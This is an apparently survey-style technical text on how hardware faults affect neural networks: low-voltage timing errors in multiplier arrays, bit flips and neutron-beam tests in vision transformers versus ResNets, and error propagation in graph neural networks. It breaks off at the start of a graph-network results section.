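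*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) describes a method that shrinks the error before it enters a layer's sums, whereas clipping acts afterward. The method multiplies the weights by a constant before storing them and divides by the same constant when reading them back. If the constant is 16, a flip that adds 2 to the stored number adds only 0.125 to the weight. At a bit error rate of 10^−4 (around 20,000 flipped bits in ResNet-50's 8-bit weights), scaling raised the network's accuracy by 54.4 percentage points. The number format needs spare room, because a scaled weight that doesn't fit would lose its value.

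A network's vulnerability to faults can vary from image to image, even at a fixed fault rate. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) injected faults into AlexNet and YOLO and found that some images were extremely sensitive while others lost almost no accuracy. Easier images tended to be less sensitive. They trained a small graph network to predict which images and layers need strict protection, and its predictions were right more than 95% of the time. Strictly protecting only those cases cut protection overhead by an average of 42% compared with choosing vulnerable layers in advance.

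## Timing errors in low-voltage multiplier arrays

Engineers risk timing errors to save energy. The energy a wire uses to switch between 0 and 1 grows with the square of the supply voltage, so lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.5 volts roughly halves it. If the clock keeps its old speed, though, some results arrive late. The resulting errors mostly affect the bits that take longest to compute, and a slow circuit keeps making the same kind of error, whereas a particle striking a chip can flip any bit.

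### Why low voltage makes circuits late

A transistor conducts well only when its gate voltage exceeds its threshold voltage, and the current it delivers depends on the margin between the two. That current has to charge the next wires and transistors before those transistors can switch, so a smaller margin makes the circuit slower. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.5 volts halves the margin from 0.4 to 0.2 volts. In a 45-nanometre process described in *Near-Threshold Computing* by Dreslinski, Wieckowski and colleagues, a standard test gate takes ten times as long to switch at 0.4 volts as at 1.1 volts.

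Transistors leave the factory with slightly different thresholds, and low voltage magnifies the effect of these differences. In the example above, a threshold that is 0.03 volts too high reduces a transistor's margin by 7.5% at 0.7 volts and by 15% at 0.5 volts. Dreslinski and colleagues estimate that manufacturing differences alone make circuit speeds vary by about 30% at normal voltage and by as much as 400% at 0.4 volts. Temperature and ripples in the power supply can each double the variation again. Memory cells also fail more often at low voltage. In a 65-nanometre process, about one cell in 10 million fails at normal voltage and about 4% fail at 0.5 volts. Designers therefore often keep the memory at a safe voltage and lower only the voltage of the arithmetic.

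Thresholds also drift upward as a chip ages. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, modelled a 256 × 256 array whose slowest path takes 1.542 nanoseconds of a 1.6-nanosecond clock cycle, so a slowdown of less than 4% causes errors. A controller can raise the voltage whenever a sensor detects a late path, but higher voltage makes the chip age faster. Over ten years the supply may climb from 0.90 to 1.02 volts. When the controller instead tolerated some errors before each increase, with an accuracy loss of up to 0.5%, the threshold drifted up to 45.8% less and the chip used 14.0% less power over its life.

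### Carries and the high bits

Chips store signed integers in two's complement, where the top bit counts as a negative number. In a 24-bit accumulator, 5 is 21 zeros followed by 101, and −3 is 22 ones followed by 01. Suppose the running sum is −3 and the next product is 8, which has a single 1 at bit 3. Both numbers have a 1 there, so the adder writes a 0 and carries a 1 to bit 4. Bits 4 to 23 of −3 are also 1, so each in turn becomes 0 and passes the carry on. The sum reaches its correct value, 5, only after the carry has travelled through these 20 positions.

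If the carry has reached every bit except bit 23 when the clock ticks, the register stores −8,388,603. If it has not reached any of the top seven bits, the register stores −131,067. In this example, the error is larger when the carry is closer to finishing. Real adders compute groups of carries in advance instead of passing them along one bit at a time. This shortens the delay, but the high bits still depend on more inputs than the low bits and tend to settle last.

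In *READ*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023) traced most timing errors to sign changes in the running sum. Across different MAC units, convolutional layers and array designs, errors were more common where the sum changed sign more often. The order of the additions does not affect the final sum, so they can be reordered to reduce sign changes with almost no new hardware. For example, with activations 3, 2, 1 and 4 and weights −2, 4, −5 and 3, the running sum goes from 0 to −6, 2, −3 and 9, changing sign four times. With the positive weights first, it goes from 0 to 8, 20, 14 and 9 and never changes sign.

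On a simulated 16 × 4 array, this kind of reordering cut the timing error rate by a factor of 7.8 on average, and by a factor of 37.9 in the best layer. The method relies on ReLU, which makes the activations zero or positive, so each product's sign follows that of its weight. It would help less in a layer whose activations can be negative.

Small error rates matter because each output needs many additions. If each multiply-add goes wrong with probability p, Zhang, Wei and colleagues estimate the probability that an output with n products is wrong as

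1 − (1 − p)^n

Each output of a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels sums 576 products, so an error rate of one in 100,000 multiplications corrupts about 0.57% of the outputs.

In *CREATE*'s timing analysis of a 22-nanometre array, the higher bits also failed more often. In *GAVINA*, Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues (2025) simulated a 12-nanometre design and found that errors were more likely when the correct result lay near certain powers of two or when a neighbouring bit was wrong. Errors also depended on the previous result. Experiments that flip bits independently at random leave out all three effects. A register that samples a changing signal can hover between 0 and 1 and disrupt the circuits after it, so the *GAVINA* design includes extra registers that give such signals time to settle.

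One array multiplies one pair of bit positions at a time, which lets it use 0.55 volts for the important bits and 0.35 volts for the rest. This improved energy efficiency by 20% with a negligible loss of accuracy on ResNet-18.

### ThUnderVolt and dropped operations

*ThUnderVolt* (Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of low voltage in large arrays. It simulated a TPU-like grid of 256 × 256 MAC units in a 45-nanometre process, with 8-bit operands and 24-bit sums. Neither of the two main methods for handling late results at the time worked well at this scale.

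One approach was to detect an error and redo the operation. A special register called a Razor flip-flop samples a signal at the clock tick and again a little later, and if the two samples differ, the signal was late. Redoing one operation adds little overhead on a small chip. But the units of a systolic array work in lockstep, so when one redoes an operation, all the others have to wait. If each of the 65,536 units makes an error once in 100,000 cycles, at least one of them makes an error in about half of all cycles. Below roughly 90% of normal voltage, the repeated work used more energy than the lower voltage saved.

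Letting timing errors through and relying on the network to absorb them sharply reduced accuracy at error rates as low as 0.1%. In one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, an error rate of 0.01% per operation produced a root mean square error 33.9 times the average correct activation.

*ThUnderVolt* gives up one product to save the sum. When a MAC unit is late, its Razor flip-flops capture the correct sum half a cycle after the tick. The next unit in the column then skips its own multiply-add and passes the corrected sum on, so the array never pauses. The output becomes

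y_i = Σ_k w_ik a_k e_(k−1)

where e_(k−1) is 0 if the previous unit was late and 1 otherwise. Only 14 of the 40 flip-flops in each unit needed this protection, which raised power by about 3.35%.

A skipped product changes the sum by at most 16,384, and usually by far less because most weights are small, whereas a late carry can change it by millions. This is why the networks could lose more than 10% of their operations without losing accuracy, though uncorrected errors at a hundredth of that rate were already harmful. (Some training methods remove connections at random on purpose.)

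Error rates also differed between layers. At 65% of normal voltage, the worst layer of a network had between 2 and 20 times the error rate of the best. The error rate rose with depth in the two smaller networks and fell with depth in the two larger ones. Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues therefore gave each layer its own voltage. They divided a total error budget equally among the layers and gave any share that a layer could not use to the others.

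The table shows how much energy this saved when they allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1%.

| Network | Accuracy with 8-bit numbers at normal voltage | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.15% | 56% |
| News topics (Reuters) | 91.32% | 56% |
| Speech (TIMIT) | 73.91% | 50% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 76.33% (top 5) | 36.3% |

The first three networks contain only fully connected layers. For AlexNet, Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues ran only the convolutional layers at low voltage, and they suggest that its 1,000 classes leave a smaller margin between the best and second-best answers. The energy figures exclude memory, so the saving for a whole chip would be smaller.

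### Predicting error rates with FATE

Simulating late signals gate by gate is slow, and would take 384 hours for AlexNet on 256 images. *ThUnderVolt* simulated only 32 of the array's 256 columns for AlexNet and injected random errors into the others at the measured rate. *FATE* (Zhang and Garg, 2018) tested this shortcut against full simulations of the three smaller networks. The shortcut ran 8 times faster, and its estimates of the timing error rate were off by 2.2% to 4.3% on average.

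Zhang and Garg also trained a small neural network, DelayNet, to predict how long one multiply-add takes. Its 72-bit input contains the 8-bit weight and the current and previous values of the 8-bit activation and the 24-bit sum. It needs the previous values because a circuit's delay depends on which wires have to change. Training took a million examples from gate-level simulation and about ten minutes. Because DelayNet predicts a delay rather than whether an error occurs, the same model works for any clock speed. It ran between 3 and 58.57 times faster than full simulation, and its predicted error rates were off by 2.7% to 6.2%. Both shortcuts estimated classification accuracy to within 2%. They could not be checked on AlexNet because the full simulation took too long.

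They then used the sampling shortcut to test sign-magnitude storage, which uses one bit for a number's sign and the rest for its size, so −3 differs from 3 in only one bit. In two's complement, small negative numbers fill the high bits with ones, and every change of sign switches all those bits. The slowest possible operation took equally long in both designs, but operations with small negative weights were much faster on average in sign-magnitude. On AlexNet, this allowed 18% more energy savings at the same accuracy.

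### A 2-nanometre array at half a volt

Maras and colleagues laid out their 32 × 32 array in a much newer process, a 2-nanometre one from the Belgian research centre imec, and confirmed that the array's slowest paths run through the adders of its 24-bit accumulators. The memory stays at 0.7 volts.

At 0.7 volts the array can run at 2.1 GHz and uses 254 milliwatts. At 0.5 volts it uses about 90 milliwatts but can only run at 1.3 GHz, or 1.0 GHz if the design allows for slow transistors. At 0.4 volts these limits drop to 0.6 and 0.4 GHz. Each operation takes less energy at low voltage, but the job takes longer. Engineers weigh the two with the energy-delay product, which is the energy a job uses multiplied by the time it takes. It was 1.45 times as high at 0.5 volts as at 0.7 volts, and 3.5 times as high at 0.4 volts. Lowering the voltage and slowing the clock to a safe speed therefore seems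 worse by this measure, and Maras and colleagues looked for a way to run at 0.5 volts with a faster clock.

In gate simulations at 0.5 volts with identical transistors, almost all the errors fell in the top 7 of the accumulator's 24 bits. When the simulations included realistic variation in threshold voltage, errors appeared as low as the 12th bit, because slow transistors delay the first stages of the carry and therefore every later stage.

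Four-bit and eight-bit operands gave nearly the same probability of a wrong output, because the long carries occur in the accumulator, which is 24 bits wide in both cases. It fills the high bits of a small negative number with copies of the sign bit. The −3 and 8 in the earlier example could also come from 4-bit operands, and the carry would still travel 20 positions.

Maras and colleagues then injected errors drawn from the simulated distribution into ResNet-50. Errors in one MAC unit reduced its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. A single flipped bit in an activation usually does far less harm because a slow unit handles many values. ResNet-50's first layer computes 112 × 112 × 64 sums, or about 803,000, and in an array of 1,024 units each unit handles about 784 of them. The slow unit also makes errors in every later layer, and many are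 large because they fall in the accumulator's high bits.

### Safe accumulator bits and the weight bound

The errors stay in the high bits, so an array can discard those bits if the network's sums fit in the rest. When a two's complement sum fits in P bits, all the higher bits are copies of its sign bit, so the lower P bits give the correct value even if late circuits corrupt the others. With P = 14, the range is −8,192 to 8,191. A sum of 3,000 with a wrong bit 20 still reads as 3,000 once the array discards the top ten bits. A true sum of 10,000 doesn't fit and would read as −6,384.

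Maras and colleagues added logic that masks the unsafe bits and stopped the clock signal to the registers behind those bits, which saves power. The changes enlarged the circuit by 1.7%. The number of safe bits depends on the clock speed, as the table shows for 0.5 volts. The last two columns give the largest sum of absolute weights that the bound below allows.

| Clock | Safe bits | Power | Energy-delay product relative to 0.7 V | Weight limit, 8-bit activations | Weight limit, 4-bit activations |
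|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GHz | 24 | 90 mW | 1.45 | 65,800 | 1,118,000 |
| 1.2 GHz | 22 | 109 mW | 1.24 | 16,400 | 280,000 |
| 1.4 GHz | 19 | 117 mW | 0.99 | 2,060 | 35,000 |
| 1.6 GHz | 17 | 124 mW | 0.80 | 514 | 8,740 |
| 1.8 GHz | 14 | 125 mW | 0.63 | 64 | 1,090 |
| 2.0 GHz | 11 | 120 mW | 0.49 | 8 | 136 |

At 2.0 GHz the array matches its speed at 0.7 volts with about half the energy-delay product, but only 11 bits remain. Power falls slightly between 1.8 and 2.0 GHz because the array switches off more of each accumulator.

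The bound comes from Colbert, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024), in *A2Q+*, who wanted narrower accumulators because they are cheaper, and not because of timing errors. Let the N-bit activations lie between c and d, so that d − c = 2^N − 1, and let the integer weights of one output channel sum to zero. If their absolute values add up to S, the positive weights add up to S/2 and the negative ones to −S/2. The sum is largest when every positive weight meets d and every negative weight meets c, which gives

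(S/2)d − (S/2)c = (S/2)(2^N − 1)

A signed P-bit register holds at most 2^(P−1) − 1. Setting the first expression no larger than the second gives

S ≤ (2^P − 2)/(2^N − 1)

For P = 14 and N = 8, the absolute values of a filter's weights can sum to at most 16,382/255, or about 64. This is a tight limit for a filter with 576 integer weights that can each range from −128 to 127. If 32 weights were 1 and 32 were −1, the other 512 would have to be zero. With 4-bit activations, the limit rises to about 1,092, an average of nearly 2 per weight. So although 4-bit operands don't prevent timing errors, they make it much easier to avoid using the unsafe bits.

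The bound protects against the worst possible input, which real images and text rarely approach. It also requires the weights to sum to zero. Without that condition, the older bound for P = 14 and N = 8 is 64.0 if the activations can be negative, almost the same as the newer bound, but only 32.0 if they run from 0 to 255, as they may after ReLU. Colbert and colleagues enforce the condition during training by subtracting the mean of each channel's weights and rounding towards zero. Their ResNet-50, trained for 12-bit accumulators, kept 95% of its original accuracy. Maras and colleagues assume a zero mean and penalise only the size of the weights, so their guarantee is weaker for layers with unsigned activations.

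### Retraining convolutional networks and transformers

Maras and colleagues fitted four models to these limits. ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 pictures, and ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 classified ImageNet photographs. ViT-B/32 is a transformer that cuts each image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. OPT-125M, a small language model, predicted text from Wikipedia. The image models' accuracy could fall by at most 1%, and the language model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, could rise by at most one point.

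Maras and colleagues started each model with 8-bit numbers in the first and last layers and 4-bit numbers elsewhere. If accuracy fell too far, they restored bits to the layers that take the least time. They then pruned the network by setting individual weights to zero. They froze the weights of layers that met the limit and trained the others further, with a penalty on every channel whose absolute weights exceeded the limit. Any layer that still needed more bits ran at a slower clock. The search tried 200 rounds of these adjustments for each model.

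Most layers of the original 8-bit models needed about 19 accumulator bits. Lower precision and pruning reduced that number and saved up to 32% of the energy. Training with the penalty saved about another 7%. The table compares the final models with the same array at 0.7 volts and 2 GHz, and with an array at 0.5 volts that avoids errors by running at 1 GHz.

| Model | Energy saved against 0.7 V | Energy saved against 0.5 V at 1 GHz | Energy-delay product relative to 0.7 V |
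|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41% | 18% | about 0.73 (average of both ResNets) |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 20% | about 0.73 (average of both ResNets) |
| ViT-B/32 | 38% | 14% | 0.80 |
| OPT-125M | 37% | 12% | 0.83 |

The ResNet figure in the last column is calculated from the average of 0.77 that Maras and colleagues report for all four models. The transformers saved nearly as much energy as the ResNets but lost more time. Many of their blocks needed 6-bit or 8-bit weights to stay within the accuracy limit, while the ResNets adapted easily to fewer bits.

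The extra precision requires a slower clock. The 8-bit integer for a given weight is about 16 times as large as the 4-bit integer, so the sums need about four more bits. A layer that fits into 14 bits with 4-bit weights can run at 1.8 GHz. With 6-bit weights it needs about 16 bits and can run at 1.6 GHz, and with 8-bit weights it needs about 18 bits and can run at 1.4 GHz. Maras and colleagues had to run many transformer layers at 1.4 to 1.8 GHz, which agrees with these figures.

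ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 are the fairest pair to compare, since both had to classify ImageNet images to the same standard. But the difference between them reflects how well each model tolerates low precision. The final models run with the unsafe bits masked, so they have almost no timing errors, and we can't tell from their results which family would better tolerate errors that masking doesn't prevent.

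Attention probably adds to the difference, although Maras and colleagues did not test this. The bound limits fixed weights, but both operands of QKᵀ are activations, so training the weights cannot enforce it there directly. In ViT-B/32 and OPT-125M, each entry of QKᵀ is a sum of 64 terms. With 8-bit operands, the worst case needs 21 or 22 accumulator bits. At 0.5 volts, the array can provide that many only up to 1.2 GHz.

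## Vision transformers and convolutional networks under the same faults

Image classification is the only task on which researchers have tested two families, convolutional networks and transformers, side by side. A vision transformer's first layer, the patch embedding, turns each square patch of the image into a token for the transformer blocks. The ViT-B/32 in the low-voltage experiments is a vision transformer, but it ran with its timing errors masked, so the evidence here comes from bit flips and neutron beams.

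### ResNets and transformers at equal bit error rates

*Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison, testing ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 against four vision transformers. ViT-B follows the original design, Swin-T lets a token attend only to tokens in the same small window of the image, and DeepViT-S and CaiT-XXS-24 modify attention so that deeper networks train well. All six models used int8 numbers and classified 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Xue and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of multiplications and additions, including those inside softmax and GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU that most transformers use), at bit error rates (BER) from 10^−11 to 10^−7.

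ResNet-18 began to lose accuracy at a BER of 3 × 10^−10, and Swin-T and CaiT at about 9 × 10^−10. As the BER rose further, the ResNets' accuracy fell quickly to zero, while the transformers' declined more gradually.

Swin-T's advantage is larger than this threefold gap, because it does more arithmetic. For a standard image, ResNet-18 does about 1.8 billion multiply-adds and Swin-T about 4.5 billion. Swin-T's accuracy therefore began to fall at about 7.5 times as many flips per image as ResNet-18's.

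Xue and colleagues also protected one part of the input at a time to see which parts mattered. In the ResNets, errors near the centre of the picture did the most harm because the object is usually there. In the transformers, the vulnerable patches were scattered across the picture, probably because attention collects information from all of it. Sensitivity also varied less between layers in the transformers than in the ResNets.

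Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, also tested both families, by flipping single bits in float32 numbers. Their two convolutional networks classified CIFAR-10 and their transformers (three sizes of DeiT) classified ImageNet, so the failure rates aren't directly comparable. The work shows why side-by-side tests are rare. Testing every possible single-bit flip in the activations takes 9.4 million injections for the tiny ResNet8 and 232 million for DeiT-Base. Bires and colleagues reduced the number by grouping values into ranges where a flip has similar effects and sampling each range. For DeiT-Tiny, this took under seven hours, whereas an older sampling method needed 111 hours for the first three layers alone.

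### An error's path through a transformer block

In these models a block computes

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(LN(x′))

where x has one row per token, LN is layer normalisation and the two additions form the residual path.

An error in a query or key changes the scores that go into softmax. Suppose a token gives three tokens the scores 1, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If a wrong key raises the third score to 1,000, the weights become 0, 0 and 1, so the output comes entirely from the third token. If it lowers that score to −1,000, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0, a much milder change. Either way, the output is still a weighted average of correct value vectors. A wrong query affects only one token's scores, unlike a wrong key. The error also stays within one attention head at first. ViT-B has 12 heads, each computing its own scores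 on 64 numbers.

Values don't pass through softmax, so if one number in a value vector is off by δ, a token that gives this vector a weight of 0.2 receives an error of 0.2δ. The output projection O then spreads that error over all 768 features of the token. One wrong value can therefore affect every number in the output of the attention stage.

The feed-forward stage handles each token separately, so an error there stays in its token until the next block's attention. In ViT-B, a wrong result in the first matrix product changes one of the token's 3,072 intermediate values. GELU leaves a large positive value almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into roughly zero, much as ReLU does. The second matrix product spreads any remaining error across the token's 768 features.

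### What layer normalisation does to one huge value

Unlike the batch normalisation in a ResNet, layer normalisation computes a new mean and standard deviation for each token. Suppose that one of the d numbers in a token's vector has become a huge value M, and that the others are negligible beside it. The mean is M/d. The outlier lies M(d − 1)/d above the mean and each of the other d − 1 numbers lies M/d below it, so the variance is

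σ² = (1/d) [(M(d − 1)/d)² + (d − 1)(M/d)²] = M²(d − 1)/d²

Dividing the distances from the mean by σ = M√(d − 1)/d gives

- √(d − 1) for the outlier
- −1/√(d − 1) for every other number

M has cancelled out. For d = 768, the outlier becomes 27.7 and every other number about −0.036, however large M was. (There is a practical limit in float32, where squaring a number above about 1.8 × 10^19 overflows to infinity.)

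The table shows the effect for a vector of 768 numbers whose healthy entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Corrupted value M | M becomes | A healthy 1 becomes | A healthy −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.93 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 26.7 | 0.23 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | 27.7 | −0.033 | −0.039 |

The normalisation hardly matters at M = 10, but by M = 10,000 it has nearly erased the difference between 1 and −1. Its effect becomes noticeable when M is around √d times the size of a normal entry, about 28 here.

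The squares of the normalised numbers always add up to d, with or without an outlier. A damaged token's length therefore can't make its queries, keys and values unusually large, and the outlier does not grow from layer to layer as it can in a convolutional network. However, the token loses its content, because each number in the next product is mostly 27.7 times a single weight, whatever the picture shows.

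The loss persists because the residual path bypasses the normalisation. M itself stays in x, and each later block normalises the same outlier again. The blocks add numbers of ordinary size, which can't cancel a value of 10,000, so the token carries almost no usable information through the rest of the network. ViT-B makes its prediction from one extra token, the class token, and a standard image has 196 patch tokens. An outlier in a random token would therefore hit the class token about once in 197 times. Otherwise the network loses one patch, and the damaged token can still disturb the others through attention.

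This helps to reconcile two opposing views of the residual path. Ko and colleagues say it preserves a corrupted value across layers, while Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, say it smooths errors out. When a stage's output is slightly wrong, the correct x dominates the sum and the error matters little, but an error of thousands remains in the sum.

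### Which operations are most fragile

Xue and colleagues measured the fragility of each kind of operation by protecting it perfectly and recording how much accuracy the model regained. They tested error rates at which each model lost 10%, 20% or 30% of its accuracy. In the ResNets, convolutions were by far the most fragile, while ReLU and the other non-linear steps mattered little. In the transformers, the matrix products of the feed-forward stage were the most fragile, much more so than those in attention.

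Xue and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to softmax limiting errors, but that can only be part of the reason. The feed-forward products in ViT-B do about 1.7 times as many multiply-adds as the attention products, so more of the flips occur there. Softmax also comes after only half of the attention arithmetic, so it can limit errors from the products for queries, keys and scores but not from those for values, the weighted average and the output projection.

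*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports that matrix products make up more than 99% of the operations in large transformers, so softmax and GELU account for very little of the arithmetic. Protecting the non-linear steps still recovered a noticeable part of the accuracy in Xue and colleagues' transformers, so a fault there probably does more harm on average than one in a matrix product. One plausible reason is that softmax uses exponentials, and an error that adds 10 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 22,000.

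Matrix products were still the larger problem overall. When Xue and colleagues protected only softmax and GELU, by zeroing results outside their normal range, the accuracy of Swin-T, DeepViT-S and CaiT still fell to nearly zero at a BER of 2 × 10^−8. Adding checksums on the matrix products restored most of the models' accuracy, even where the unprotected versions had lost more than 50%.

In *Evaluation and mitigation of faults affecting Swin Transformers*, Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023) studied single faults in a float32 Swin-T. They either fixed one bit of a weight at 0 or 1, or flipped one bit in a layer's output. The table shows how often the predicted class changed.

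| Part of Swin-T | Stuck bit in a weight | Flipped bit in an output |
|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 3.08% | 5.24% |
| First group of blocks | 2.58% | 1.89% |
| Second group | 2.40% | 1.80% |
| Third group | 2.71% | 1.37% |
| Fourth group | 1.17% | 0.78% |
| Final classifier | 1.22% | 1.54% |
| Whole network | 2.49% | 1.73% |

A random bit flip in a float32 number has a 1 in 32 (3.1%) chance of hitting the top exponent bit. The rates of changed outputs in the transformer blocks are all lower than that, which would fit a network where flips in other bits rarely matter. In the patch embedding, at least two-fifths of the harmful flips must have hit other bits. These rates can't be compared with the 0.25% reported for ResNet-50, because that network used int8, which has no exponent bits.

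Within the blocks, faults in the weights that produce queries, keys and values were the least harmful, and those in the output projection were the most harmful. This agrees with the algebra, since no softmax or similar function follows the projection. Gavarini and colleagues found that clipping a layer's outputs, which works well in convolutional networks, protects Swin-T less. They combined clipping with setting weights and inputs outside their normal range to zero. The share of weight faults that were harmful fell from 2.49% to 0.00002%, but the share of output faults that were harmful only halved. Their version took 69% longer to run.

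### Vision transformers in a neutron beam

The experiments above all used single-bit faults or independent random flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a GPU at the gate level for over three million simulator hours and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the flip patterns that faults produced. Beam tests don't assume a flip pattern, but the ones on vision transformers did not include a convolutional network for comparison.

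Coelho and colleagues irradiated Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small 8-bit accelerator, for 266 hours while it ran six vision transformers. This equals about 258 billion hours of natural exposure, or 29 million years (the article gives 258 billion years, which looks like a mix-up of units). CCT, which uses overlapping convolutions to make its tokens, had the lowest rate of silent errors of the six. ViT-8, a plain vision transformer with the same number of attention heads, had 1.71 times CCT's rate, and the larger ViT-16 had 5.31 times ViT-8's rate.

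To locate the dangerous errors, Coelho and colleagues ran parts of the two plain transformers alone in the beam, saved the corrupted outputs and inserted them into the full models. A transformer layer produced the most errors, but these rarely changed the answer. Errors in the patch embedding changed it in about 15% of cases in ViT-8 and 20% in ViT-16. The researchers suggest running the patch embedding more than once as a safeguard, which would add little computation because it does very little arithmetic.

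In these partial runs, errors that changed the answer were no larger on average than errors that didn't. In the float32 results for convolutional networks, by contrast, size separated harmful errors from harmless ones. The difference is probably because an 8-bit chip caps every layer's output, so where an error enters and how it spreads matter more.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models*, by Roquet and colleagues, evaluates 12 vision transformers on two generations of NVIDIA GPU, using more than 70 hours in a neutron beam and more than 600 hours of software fault simulation. They used the results to build corrections into the models. These corrections fixed 90.7% of the critical failures and added as little as 5.61% to the running time.

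### Disagreements over model size, Swin and patch embedding

Ko and colleagues disagree with Xue and colleagues about which family tolerates faults better. They flipped random bits in the bfloat16 weights and activations of ResNet-50 and two Llama language models, and found that the language models failed at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower. They suggest that attention and the residual path are responsible, but the Llama models are also much larger, which may also contribute. The table estimates how many weights had their top exponent bit flipped at the error rates where the models failed.

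| Model | Weights | BER where some runs fail | Top-bit flips in weights | BER where most runs fail | Top-bit flips in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 10^−8 | 0.3 | 10^−7 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 10^−10 | 0.1 | 10^−9 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 10^−10 | 0.8 | 10^−9 | 8 |

Counted this way, the three models fail after a similar number of serious flips, and most of the gap disappears. However, weights aren't the whole explanation. In the test that flipped only top exponent bits at a rate of 10^−11, Llama-3.2-1B had about 0.01 weight flips per trial, yet one trial in ten collapsed. Flips in activations must have caused most of those failures, and a language model can pass such an error on to later tokens as it generates them. The Llama models also had a different task, answering multiple-choice questions. For image classifiers, the int8 comparison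 by Xue and colleagues is the better guide.

The studies also disagree about Swin. It was among the sturdier models in Xue and colleagues' tests, but Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, found it more fragile than ViT and DeiT. They flipped bits in stored float32 weights, leaving out the top exponent bit, and tested tiny, small and base versions of each model on CIFAR-10. Larger models also did worse. Part of Swin's disadvantage may come from size, because the tiny Swin has about 29 million weights and the tiny ViT and DeiT have about 6 million each, so Swin takes about five times as many flips at the same BER. Size can't explain a difference between the base versions, which have nearly the same number of weights. The designs that best tolerate faults in stored weights may not be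 the ones that best tolerate faults in int8 arithmetic.

The studies agree that the patch embedding is a weak point but disagree about convolution's part in it. Gavarini and colleagues suspect that Swin-T's patch embedding is fragile because it contains the network's only convolution, while Coelho and colleagues found that convolutions made the tokens more reliable. Swin-T's filter covers 4 × 4 pixels and moves four pixels at a time, so it never covers a pixel twice and is equivalent to multiplying each patch by a weight matrix. CCT's filters overlap, whereas Swin-T's do not, so neighbouring tokens in CCT share some information and can partly make up for a damaged one. Swin-T's weakness more likely comes from the layer's position, since every later block depends on its output and no residual path carries a correct copy around it.

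## Bit flips in graph neural networks

In a graph neural network, an error in one node's values travels only along links, one link per layer, whereas attention in a vision transformer can carry an error from any token to any other. Many widely used graph networks have just two layers, so such an error does not travel far. But all nodes share the same weights, so a wrong weight can corrupt the values of every node.

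### How message passing spreads an error

In message passing, neighbouring nodes exchange values. A graph convolution multiplies an error passing from node u to its neighbour v by 1/√(d_u d_v), where d_u and d_v are the nodes' link counts, including each node's link to itself.

In an example graph of five nodes, A is linked to B, C and D, and D is also linked to E. Counting self-links, A has four links, D has three, and B, C and E have two each. B keeps 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5 of its own value and passes 1/√(2 × 4) = 0.354 of it to A. Each node has one feature, both layers have a weight of 1, and all values are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.

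The table shows how far off each node's value is in three cases. In two of them, the input of one node, B or A, is too large by 8. In the third, every input is 1 and the first layer's weight is 9 instead of 1.

| Node | B wrong, after layer 1 | B wrong, after layer 2 | A wrong, after layer 1 | A wrong, after layer 2 | Weight wrong, after layer 1 | Weight wrong, after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
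| A | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 7.0 |

B's error never reaches E, which is three links away, because two layers carry it only two links. A has more links, so its error reaches the whole graph after two layers. The wrong weight makes every node's value wrong by about 7 to 10. The second layer barely changes the size of these errors, because each node combines values that are all wrong in the same direction.

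Real networks have many features per node, and a wrong weight matters only where its input isn't zero. In Cora, each input feature records whether a document contains a particular word. A wrong weight in the first layer therefore affects the documents that contain that word and the documents within two links of them. A wrong weight in the second layer changes the score of one category for every document in which the hidden feature it multiplies is active.

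Other graph networks scale errors differently. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' values without dividing them, so each neighbour receives the full error. A graph attention network (GAT) uses softmax to weight each neighbour's value. As in a transformer, softmax keeps each weight at or below 1 but doesn't limit the value itself. Scaling does little to contain the largest errors, since a float32 error of 10^38 is still 10^36 after a hundredfold reduction.

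### Error rates at which accuracy falls

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *PyGFI*, ran the first study of how hardware errors affect graph networks. They tested four designs.

- GCN is Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network.
- GAT is the attention version.
- The Chebyshev network replaces the single matrix Â with a polynomial of the graph's matrix.
- SGC is a simplified GCN that drops the non-linear step between the layers and merges their weights into one matrix.

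Each network sorted the documents in three citation datasets, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, into three to seven categories. Without faults, the networks' accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 82.7%.

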